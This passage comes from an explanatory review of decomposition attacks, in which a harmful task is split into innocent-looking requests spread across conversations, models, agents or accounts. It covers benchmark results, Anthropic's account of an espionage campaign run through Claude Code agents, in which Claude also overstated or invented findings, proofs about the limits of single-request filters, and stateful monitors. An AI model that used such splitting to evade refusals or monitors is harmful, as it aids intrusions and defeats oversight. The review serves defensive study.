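If success is a matter of degree, counting forbidden outputs can't measure it. Glukhov and colleagues instead compare the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after questioning the model:

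$$\text{leak} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose one contestant has narrowed clue 17 down to ten equally likely words, and the crossing letters raise their confidence in the right one from 0.1 to 0.9. Another contestant starts with a thousand candidates and goes from 0.001 to 0.009. Both become nine times as confident, and the logarithm of that increase is about 2.2. The leak is this logarithm multiplied by the final probability, which gives about 1.98 for the first contestant, who now almost certainly has the word, and 0.02 for the second, who is still almost certain to lose. For someone who goes from 80% to 90% sure, the leak is only 0.11, because the assistant added little.

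The measure requires questions with known answers, so Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They kept the biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent these to a larger model whose inputs and outputs Llama Guard checked, then used the replies to answer the original question.

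With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on biology, equivalent to going from 25% to 81% confidence on a question with four options. PAIR, the jailbreak that keeps rewording a request, leaked 0.43. An attack typically took six exchanges, and Llama Guard flagged an average of 0.34 of them in splitting attacks and 1.15 in PAIR attacks. Splitting also leaked more than PAIR in the other three comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance.

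WMDP questions are a poor test of refusals, however. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them when asked directly, so an attacker would have no reason to split them up.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can also send different parts of a task to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A leading model will do the difficult part, and a weak model with poor safeguards will do the easy one. Only the parts sent to the leading model have to be acceptable to it.

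In one test, the attacker had 300 tasks, each to produce a working program with a particular security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The table gives success rates for five weak models. In the middle column, the same weak model did both parts of the split task.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
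| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of the tasks, whether or not they were split. Llama 2 70B completed at most about 3% alone and 43% with Opus. Splitting tasks without the stronger model made little difference or lowered the success rate, so the gain came from combining the models. The other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B could already complete a quarter of the tasks alone and doubled its rate with Opus, while Mixtral gained six percentage points. Language models wrote the tasks and graded the results, and all these models are now obsolete.

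### How far refusals fall

Later studies chose tasks that safeguarded models refuse when asked to do the whole task. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that a safe model refuses, a weak model gets wrong and a capable model could answer if it were willing. They used GPT-4.1 to make WMDP questions more dangerous. They kept the questions on which three capable models agreed on the answer, then those that Claude refused, then those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates, along with some on cybersecurity.

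The attacker could call the strong model up to twelve times per question, and used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to split the question and combine the answers. The table shows the share of biology questions the attacker got right. The last two columns give the scores for the best of four jailbreaks and the better of two ways of splitting the question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
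|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Jailbreaks did at least as well as splitting on four of the seven models. GPT-5 is the most important exception, because it resisted jailbreaks far better than the others but still revealed half the answers when the attacker split the questions. Better training against jailbreaks may therefore leave splitting as the stronger method, although one model is weak evidence for a trend.

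The same thing happens when models act as agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working with a simulated company's databases, files and messages. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine steps. The agent received each step without its earlier conversation history, so only changes to the files and databases carried over.

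Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into steps, they refused a step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share of tasks they completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had weaker safeguards. Its refusal rate fell from 23.8% to 1.8%, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

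Coding agents refused even less often. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 sequences of three routine-looking work tickets that together introduce a security flaw into a web application. The attacker, such as a malicious employee, writes the tickets and never tells the agent their purpose. Nine agents each produced an exploitable flaw in 53.3% to 85.9% of the sequences, and together they refused two of about 5,400 tickets.

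Steinberg and Gal also gave four of the agents each sequence as a single request. In another version, the agent kept all three tickets in its memory. The table shows how often each agent produced the flaw.

| Agent | One request | Three tickets, separate sessions | Three tickets, one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 53.3% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 61.8% | 60% |
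| GPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 85.9% | 63% |

When asked for everything at once, the Claude models mostly refused, while the GPT models mostly wrote a safe version. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of splitting, because some of the single requests may have stated the harmful aim, which the split versions hid. Steinberg and Gal describe the single request as an ordinary ticket that doesn't ask for a vulnerability, but several of the refusals they quote were on the grounds that it does.

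Keeping the tickets in memory closed 35% of the gap between the single request and the separate sessions for GPT-5.3, 26% for Sonnet, 20% for Opus and 4% for GPT-5.4. These figures, based on Steinberg and Gal's own rates, are well below the "about half" they report. Most of this failure would therefore remain even if the agent remembered all three tickets, which contain the evidence it needs.

### Checks that the parts are harmless

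A split task creates an information gap only if a harmless user could send the same requests. If one part is openly harmful, answering it is an ordinary failure to refuse, so it matters how each study checked whether the parts were harmless.

Kothamasu and colleagues showed each DecompBench step on its own to three guard models that had not been used to build the benchmark. The guards labelled about 97% of the steps harmless, and people who checked 150 of the labels nearly always agreed. But tasks average six steps, so if the other 3% were spread evenly, about one task in six would contain a flagged step, which is close to the highest refusal rate among the agents.

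In MOSAIC-Bench, a program attacks the finished software automatically. Steinberg and Gal kept a sequence only if this attack failed after one ticket and after two, and worked after all three. This shows that the code is safe until the last ticket, but not that each ticket looks innocent. To check that, they relied on their own screening and on five outside reviewers, who read the tickets for 21 sequences and rarely found them suspicious. Automated code reviewers had approved those 21 sequences most often, so the result may not hold for the other 178.

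The questions in Brown and colleagues' benchmark were less innocuous. Llama Guard could barely distinguish their split questions from similar ones about WMDP material that models answer freely (AUC 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing). The strong models were more cautious. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the split questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so the attack achieved its results with more than half of its questions unanswered.

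All these checks test whether a part looks harmless to someone who reads its text, which is a weaker condition than having a matched control. An agent could also find evidence that the requests leave out. A coding agent that starts on the third ticket can read the code from the first two. In DecompBench, a step may refer to a file from an earlier step, and the file can reveal more than the request does. Part of the failure in both benchmarks is therefore that agents don't infer the harm from evidence they could find, and an agent trained to inspect the combined result could do better. The crossword assistant can't do this, because the other four answers are in conversations that it can't read.

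### Checks that the whole gives the attacker something new

An attacker who could have done the task anyway gains nothing from splitting it. Brown and colleagues define the gain, or "uplift", on a set of tasks T as the attacker's success rate minus that of a weak model without safeguards:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates the attacker's gain, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer but an attacker who gets only refusals can still guess. The weak model scored close to random guessing, which is about 25% if the questions have four options, so the uplift is nearer 25 percentage points than 49. That is still a large gain on questions chosen to be too hard for the weak model.

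Splitting made results worse on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answers directly. Since extra calls and computation did not help on their own, the improvement on refused questions must come from the strong model's knowledge. The "correct" answers are those on which three models agreed, so some could be wrong.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave the 253 whole tasks in DecompBench to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, even though it never refused, so willingness alone is not enough to complete the tasks. However, they did not give this model the split tasks, and splitting seems to make tasks easier as well as less suspicious. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused only a quarter of the whole tasks, yet its success rate doubled after splitting. A weak model might therefore manage some of the steps without help from a stronger one.

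The evidence of harm is strongest in MOSAIC-Bench, because an attack on running software either works or fails. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand, and all of them worked. But the benchmark doesn't compare the attacker with someone who lacks the agent. A person who can design three tickets that combine into a particular flaw can probably write the flaw too. The attacker mainly gains a way to get the flaw into a product through someone else's agent.

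### More capable models as suppliers

Liao and colleagues asked whether a better model supplies more useful parts of a harmful task, even if it is no more willing to help with harm. They had a Qwen2.5 14B model without refusals split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions. Eight models answered the questions in separate sessions, and the Qwen model combined each set of answers. Four language models then compared the combined answers in pairs and chose the one in each pair that would help more with the harmful aim.

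Within both the Qwen3 and the Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to supply more useful answers. The refusal rates varied in a less orderly way:

| Model | Refused outright | Refused in part | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
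| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the most likely to detect a problem, refusing at least partly in a fifth of cases. Its answers still compared well with those of the other models. A partial refusal, which withholds one detail and explains the rest, works well against an open request for that detail but less well against an attacker who wanted only the rest. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright more often than GPT-5.2, and its answers were less useful to the attacker.

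These comparisons rank the models against one another and do not measure uplift over having no model. Liao and colleagues add that some of the judges agreed poorly, and that experts would have to review the results before anyone could draw conclusions about real harm.

They also prove a theorem about why better models might carry more risk. Let R be the probability that a model's answers join into something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for answers drawn from the ideal distribution that the model's training data implies. With k questions,

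$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_i}$$

where Δᵢ measures how far the model's answers to question i are from the ideal ones. As a model improves, each Δᵢ shrinks and R has to approach R*. If the training data contains the scattered pieces of something dangerous, R* is high and a good enough model must reproduce that risk. If the pieces are missing, the theorem predicts no danger.

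The bound is probably too loose to be informative about current models. The two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, and the bound reaches 1 when five questions each have a Δ of 0.4. Δ adds up over every token of an answer, so a deviation of only 0.001 per token would reach 0.4 after 400 tokens. The experiment with real models provides better evidence than the theorem does that larger models give more help to attackers who split tasks.

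### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

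The attackers built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks and handed them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents lacked the wider context. The software, which held S in the notation above, tracked the operation, decided what came next and combined results from different sessions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation.

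Besides splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, but the report gives no way to separate its effect from that of the splitting. The cover story suited the split requests because security testers with permission send many of the same requests as intruders. These testers are the matched controls. They differ from intruders in having a contract with the system's owner, which a user can claim in a request but can't prove.

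During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The company could observe only the use of Claude, so its report may leave out work that the group did with other tools.

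### Splitting the task and joining the answers

A decomposition attack works only if the attacker knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in *LLM Censorship*. Any forbidden text can be split into letters, and no developer would stop a model from writing letters. But someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Splitting a task is therefore useful only if combining the parts takes less knowledge than doing the task without the model.

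Language models can supply some of that knowledge. Brown and colleagues split questions using a 7B model that could not answer them itself. Skill at splitting harmless questions evidently carries over to harmful ones. When the researchers trained the model on 700 splits of harmless exam questions and let it ask more sub-questions, its success rate with o3 as the strong model rose from 52.0% to 68.8%.

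Combining the answers seems harder to delegate. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 13B and 70B received the same kind of help from Claude 3 Opus, but the 13B model succeeded 4.0% of the time and the 70B model 42.7%. In DecompBench, 68% to 97% of the failures on split tasks were errors in doing the work, and the rest were refusals. Good splits can also be difficult to design. Steinberg and Gal discarded about half of some 400 candidate sequences, most often because the final attack did not work reliably. They discarded about a quarter of the rejected sequences because the division into tickets was implausible.

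A request to split a harmful task has to reveal the whole aim, which the separate parts don't, so refusal training can teach a model to refuse it. Existing safeguards don't always block such requests, since GPT-4o split the tasks in DecompBench. An attacker can also use an open model without refusals, as Liao and colleagues did, or plan the split without any model.

The ability to coordinate such work may now matter more than technical skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only people the company caught, so it misses anyone who split a task well enough to escape notice.

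## Can a judge of single requests catch harm that comes from combination?

A contestant and an honest solver who get stuck on the same crossing clue may type it into the assistant word for word, so the assistant receives the same text from two people with different plans. How much this limits refusal training depends on how often attackers and harmless users send the same requests, and on what a developer is willing to give up to stop the attackers.

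### One text from a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people send an identical request, and two of them are attackers collecting parts for a harmful task. A single-request check refuses the request with some probability r. It can't use a higher r for the attackers, because nothing in its input identifies them. On average it refuses 2r attackers and 998r harmless users, or 499 harmless users for each attacker, whatever the value of r.

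Refusal training can change only r. Imagine that the developer somehow knows which two senders are attackers and labels their requests as harmful. With α as the weight on harmful examples, the part of the training loss that concerns this text is

$$-2\alpha \log r - 998(1-\alpha)\log(1-r)$$

and it is smallest when

$$r = \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + 998(1-\alpha)}$$

| Weight on harmful examples (α) | Refusal probability (r) | Attackers refused, of 2 | Harmless users refused, of 998 |
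|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 16.6% | 0.33 | 165 |
| 0.998 | 50% | 1 | 499 |
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 998 |

Adding refusal examples for the text has the same effect as raising α. If the developer adds copies until there are as many refusals as answers, 998 of each, the model refuses half the attackers and half of everyone else. In practice, the people who label training data read only the text, so they would probably mark all 1,000 requests as harmless, and r would stay near zero.

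A guard that waits for the model's draft answer did well against nested tasks, but here the draft can't distinguish between users, because everyone who sends the same text gets an answer from the same distribution. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that no signal a service computes from the requests it has received can reveal which users will pool their answers elsewhere. This includes draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activations.

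Most real requests are not exact duplicates. Let P be the distribution of texts that attackers send and Q the distribution that harmless users send. For any rule that reads only the text,

$$\text{refusal rate for attackers} - \text{refusal rate for harmless users} \le d(P, Q)$$

where d is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all texts x. It is 0 when the two groups write alike and 1 when they never send the same text. Better training can help a rule use more of the difference between the groups, but it can't create one. The attackers also choose P, and they can try to make it resemble Q.

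A developer may still decide to refuse. If stopping one attacker prevents harm H, and turning away one harmless user does harm C, refusing all 1,000 people is worthwhile when 2H > 998C, or H > 499C. Protecting a crossword prize wouldn't justify that, but preventing the use of a weapon that could kill thousands might.

### The mosaic argument

This problem is general only if harmful tasks divide into parts that a developer has to permit. Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* that they do, because any complex text breaks down into parts as small as letters, which a useful model must be free to produce. If a user requests each part in a new conversation, a filter can enforce its list of permitted texts perfectly and still miss the forbidden combination.

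Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to a model with only two permitted answers, as if the crossword assistant could say only "yes" or "no". A contestant could ask whether the first letter of the answer to clue 17 comes before N in the alphabet, then keep narrowing it down. There are about 11.9 million five-letter strings, and 24 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. The researchers conclude that a filter on outputs can guarantee safety only if it permits a single output. But every question in this attack mentions clue 17, so a filter on requests could stop it, and they acknowledge that the attack relies on weak filtering of inputs.

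The mosaic argument also assumes that the attacker knows how to join the parts. If the parts are single letters, an attacker who can join them into the answer already knows it. The argument therefore guarantees that parts will look innocent only when they are too small to help the attacker. Whether parts large enough to help also look innocent will vary by task, and Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case.

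They describe one exception, a model restricted to a fixed list of approved prompts and answers, because its developer could in principle check every combination in advance. But 1,000 approved answers form about 8 trillion sets of five, and the model would be little more than a lookup table.

Several papers from 2026 prove similar results for AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal example in which one agent has capability u₁ and another has u₂. Each agent is safe alone, but together they gain access to a forbidden capability that requires both u₁ and u₂. Spera concedes that the phenomenon is well known in logic and computer security. Of 900 recorded tool-using runs, 42.6% contained a step that needed several things at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not how often they are harmful.

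*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a similar construction to rule out a list of approved agents where a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. Suppose agent A₁ is safe with B₂ and A₂ is safe with B₁, but A₁ is unsafe with B₁. All four agents must be on the list because each belongs to a safe pair, but the list then includes both members of the unsafe pair. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to add-on skills for agents. Vetting each skill alone can't reveal a capability that exists only in the combination.

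These proofs show that approving each part doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe, but refusing a part can still prevent harm. In Spera's example, removing u₁ makes the forbidden capability unreachable. The proofs don't address how much harmless use would be lost along with u₁, which is what matters to a developer.

### A stronger claim about classifiers

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, claim to prove that a classifier that judges steps individually will miss some harm that comes from their combination, however much it is improved. They studied simulated office systems in which a user sends one request, a planning model divides it into three steps, and other agents carry them out. In one example, an employee asks the system to keep a cloud dashboard supplied with customer account data so that board members can view it on personal devices. Fetching,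 reformatting and publishing the data are each routine, but together they put personal data outside the company without the required approval. Ten of 14 such requests counted as successful attacks.

The proof depends on a "fragmentation score", which is 1 minus the highest harm score that any classifier in a chosen set gives to any step of the plan. According to one theorem, a plan passes every classifier with blocking threshold τ exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − τ, which only restates the definition. According to another, a successful attack has safe steps and an unsafe plan. This is also true by definition if "safe" means that the chosen classifiers passed the step. Neither theorem rules out a better classifier that gives the same steps higher scores.

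The experiments suggest that a better classifier could help. When Ahad and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason through the 14 plans, it found a violation within a single step of each. They give no matching figure for harmless plans, so the model may have flagged too much. Still, they conclude that the gap is between detecting surface patterns and reasoning about meaning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that no upgrade could help.

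The proposed defence is a judge that reads the whole plan before any agent starts work. It detected all ten attacks, but this result is circular because a plan counted as an attack only if the same judge had labelled it unsafe. It raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, but with so few plans, the actual false positive rate could still be around 30%. The judge had to cite the clause of company policy that a plan broke, while the classifiers that checked the steps were general-purpose filters for things like toxic language. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from having access to the policy.

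These attacks are also a poor test of the information gap, because the user sends a single message and the system has the whole plan before it acts. A check that worked out what the plan will do would have the evidence it needs. The failure is therefore an inference gap, closer to a nested task than to a task split across conversations.

### Limiting what each answer reveals

If a filter can't identify the attackers, it could limit how much anyone learns from an answer. Glukhov and colleagues examine this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, using their measure of how much an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer rises. Suppose a filter keeps the expected leak from each answer below ε. After k answers in separate conversations,

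$$\text{total leak} \le k\varepsilon + \text{a term for dependence between the answers}$$

The extra term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed, and the leaks then simply add up.

Glukhov and colleagues illustrate the cost with a filter that returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the expected leak below ε, they set

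$$t = \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)$$

where L is the largest expected leak from any one answer. If an empty reply is worth nothing, a harmless user's expected benefit falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose that a crossword answer can leak at most 0.5, and that the developer wants a total leak of at most 0.5 over five independent answers. Then ε is 0.1 and t is 0.2, so honest solvers get a reply one time in five. If a contestant can ask 50 questions, t falls to 0.02. Asking the same question again also counts towards the total, so persistence gradually defeats the filter unless the developer caps the number of questions.

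They also prove a bound for every filter that limits leakage in this way. A harmless user can learn at most ε, plus whatever remains uncertain about the user's question once the dangerous answer is known, plus what the reply reveals about permitted conclusions. Someone with an unrelated question can therefore still learn a lot. The bound is tightest for matched controls, such as a poet who wants the same word as the contestant.

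To get the guarantee, the developer has to specify which questions are dangerous, what attackers might already believe and how many answers they can collect. The filter must also limit what the best-placed attacker could learn from the most revealing answer, which may make it far stricter than most situations need. A filter without a guarantee might achieve a better balance in practice, so only developers who want a proven limit are certain to face the trade-off.

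### A test with matched controls

Public collections of conversations don't record what people did with the answers, which makes it hard to measure how well filters can separate attackers from harmless users. Sun and colleagues instead built a test from 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop the procedure. Each of the other 491 had an unauthorised goal that two commercial models refused when asked outright. The attacker was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that did not refuse requests. For a task to qualify, the attacker had to fail at it alone, then split it into requests that a commercial model answered one at a time. The answers also had to pass automatic tests both separately and when joined, and 262 tasks met all these conditions.

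The researchers use "operation" to mean a piece of functionality that a task needs. For every operation, language models wrote requests set in harmless contexts, with different languages, organisations and tones. A request counted as a matched control only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks for which every operation had at least ten controls. Together, these tasks need 365 operations and have 11,393 controls.

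On tasks held back for evaluation, the researchers compared 81 of the attacker's requests with 2,491 matched controls and 720,000 ordinary requests from WildChat. Two of the filters they tested read only the current request: a simple classifier that learns patterns of words and characters, and IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian. The table gives AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Filter | Requests for a needed operation and ordinary requests | Attacker's requests and matched controls | The same, after removing shared text |
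|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.723 | 0.659 | 0.499 |

The near-perfect score of 0.9999 arose because every matched control happened to open with the same 162 characters, which none of the attacker's requests contained. When the researchers deleted the background passage that these characters introduced, both filters did no better than chance. Six other scores, most of which also used earlier requests, ended up between 0.50 and 0.54.

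The word-pattern filter was good at recognising requests for a needed operation, but it couldn't identify which users would combine the answer with other answers. The researchers set thresholds meant to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. The word-pattern filter blocked slightly more than 1% of the controls, and 94.6% of attacks still succeeded. Granite Guardian blocked nearly 0.5% of ordinary requests but no requests for a needed operation, so every attack succeeded.

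The AUC estimates are imprecise because there were only 81 attack requests. Their 95% intervals reach about 0.55 and 0.56, so a weak signal is possible. Language models wrote the controls to match the attacks, so the test shows that requests for the same function can look alike whatever their purpose, but not how often real users send such requests. For the attack success rates, the researchers rotated which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's. This assumes that wording reveals nothing about the sender, which only the AUC comparison tests.

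### The price of stopping a task

If filters can't pick out the attacker's request, they can still block everyone who asks for something the attacker needs. Sun and colleagues calculate the best result available at a given cost when the attacker gets one attempt at each operation:

$$\text{lowest attack success} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

B is the average number of matched controls that the defender blocks during one campaign, meaning one complete run by the attacker. D is the sum, across all tasks, of the smallest number of matched controls for any operation in each task. Attack success is the chance of completing the task most likely to succeed.

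To prove the formula, suppose an operation has c matched controls and the attacker's request could equally well be any of the c + 1 requests. A defender who blocks the attacker's request with probability p also blocks pc controls on average. The defender can stop a task while blocking the fewest controls by targeting the operation that has the fewest, d. Stopping the task with probability s therefore blocks at least ds controls on average, and stopping every task with that probability blocks at least Ds. Setting B = Ds gives the formula's attack success of 1 − s. The defender can reach this limit by making one random choice per campaign, either to block the operation with the fewest controls in every task or to block nothing.

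In the simplest case, each of the 365 operations has one matched control. Stopping each task then requires blocking one control, so D is 91, or 24.93% of the controls. This is close to a quarter because each task needs about four operations and the defender has to block only one of them. If the defender will block only 1% of controls, B is 3.65 and attacks still succeed 96% of the time.

The defender does slightly better on the full dataset, where operations have between 10 and 53 controls, because it can choose to refuse those with fewer controls. D is 1,998, so stopping every task means refusing 17.54% of the 11,393 controls. If the defender can refuse at most 1% of controls, attack success is still about 94%. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest refused controls means refusing 2.23% of controls.

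Choosing what to block matters a great deal. A filter that refused each operation independently with probability 24.93% would turn away just as many harmless users, but an attacker with a task that takes four operations would still get all four answers about 32% of the time.

The limit applies even to a defender who knows exactly what each request supplies and has the full request history, so a single-request check can't do better than the limit under the same assumptions. Attackers who can retry do better than the formula predicts. Harmless users who form recognisable groups can make the defender's job easier.

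### When refusing a part is worth the cost

The limit assumes that attackers write like everyone else, and some won't. If a rule refuses 60% of attackers and 10% of harmless users, then in the example with 1,000 requests it refuses an average of 1.2 attackers and about 100 harmless users. That is about 83 harmless users refused for each attacker refused, instead of 499. Small advantages also add up when an attacker splits a task across several requests. If a check has an independent 5% chance of catching each request, it interrupts about a quarter of six-part attacks on the first attempt.

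Some parts of a split task reveal the attacker because they are harmful in themselves. Pramod and colleagues observe that agents working through such a task often commit smaller harms, such as accessing login details, several steps before the one that completes the attack. A model can learn to refuse such a step from ordinary examples if the request for it is openly harmful.

But careful attackers can remove these signs. Sun and colleagues compared 347 harmless versions of requests written by the attacker's own model with versions from another model. Both single-request filters rated the attacker's model as less suspicious (AUC 0.27 and 0.30, where 0.5 is chance), so a filter that relied on this difference would have favoured the attacker. Checks on wording are therefore worth having when they need few resources, mainly because they catch people who don't bother to rewrite their requests.

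The case for refusal is stronger when a necessary part has few harmless uses. If only ten people send a request and two are attackers, refusing all ten turns away four harmless users per attacker. If no harmless user sends it, d is zero for that task, and the defender can stop it without refusing any harmless users. If the model still answers such a request, it has a coverage gap, and more refusal examples should help.

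Nobody has measured how often harmful tasks contain a rare part. The control counts in Sun and colleagues' dataset reflect how many acceptable variants language models produced, so they don't show how many people want the function. The researchers also left out 171 of the 262 suitable tasks because at least one operation had fewer than ten controls. To use a rare part, a developer must know in advance that the harmful task needs it. Experts might be able to list the unusual steps in making a particular weapon, but doing the same for all harmful software looks hopeless.

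Blocking one part of a task stops the whole task only if the attacker can neither do without that part nor get it elsewhere. The programs in Sun and colleagues' tests fail if any operation is missing. Missing information is often easier to work around. A contestant with four of the five letters has at most 26 candidates left and can finish with a dictionary. An attacker may also find the missing part in a textbook or get it from a weaker model. Refusal therefore helps most when the blocked part is too difficult to get elsewhere, but many harmless users also want a strong model for difficult work. Refusing their requests is easier to justify when several harmful tasks need the same part. In one calculation by Sun and colleagues, the share of matched controls blocked in order to stop every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41% when 80% of the operations served more than one task.

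A provider can also refuse a whole subject, so that it doesn't have to identify the attackers or the crucial part. This may have little effect on overall traffic. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, requests for the needed operations made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so refusing all of them would raise the overall false positive rate by at most 0.061 percentage points. The whole burden would fall on people with a legitimate need for those answers, such as security engineers or chemists. Refusing a subject can be reasonable when one successful attack would be catastrophic and few harmless users need the subject, but it's a poor way to prevent ordinary fraud or vandalism.

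Refusing a subject also works only for requests that are recognisably about it. If the crossword assistant refused to discuss any clue in the prize puzzle, a contestant could still ask for a five-letter synonym of "harbour" without mentioning a crossword. To block that request, the assistant would also have to refuse a poet looking for the same word.

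## Monitors that compare requests across conversations and accounts

A stateful monitor stores earlier requests, so it can detect combinations that honest people are less likely to send. For example, a crossword contestant trying to solve clue 17 might ask for a synonym for "harbour" and then ask about the five clues that cross it. Each question is ordinary, but a poet who wanted the synonym would have no reason to ask about the other clues. To detect the combination, the monitor must first identify which requests belong together, which is much harder if the contestant spreads them over several accounts.

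### Adding up suspicion within one account

An attacker who uses only one account is the easiest to track. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning could improve a monitor that checks one request at a time. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of their prompts, including examples of the exact attacks, which raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 on split questions and from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks. Even after fine-tuning, it recognised split questions only slightly better than it had recognised jailbreaks before. The harmless prompts were parts of other questions, so the guard could also use differences in topic that matched controls would have removed.

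The researchers then had the monitor judge each user instead of each request. A simple version reads up to about 100 of the user's latest requests. It worked when half of an attacker's requests served the harmful task, but failed when most were unrelated, because the older evidence was no longer among the requests it read.

A better version scores every request for suspicion as it arrives and keeps the 30 with the highest scores from the account's whole history. A language model reads these 30, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so this method seems to need a judge that can reason about several requests together. Large numbers of unrelated requests still raised the false positive rate of every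 classifier in the test.

Brown and colleagues built each user's history by sampling prompts at random. Their test therefore shows that a monitor can add up weak signs of harm, but gives less evidence about whether it would recognise one particular task. They also assume that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account. They concede that attackers can open more accounts, but point out that this takes effort and money, and that frequent switching may look unusual.

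### Clustering requests from every account

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, drop the assumption of a single account and compare requests from everyone. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
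3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
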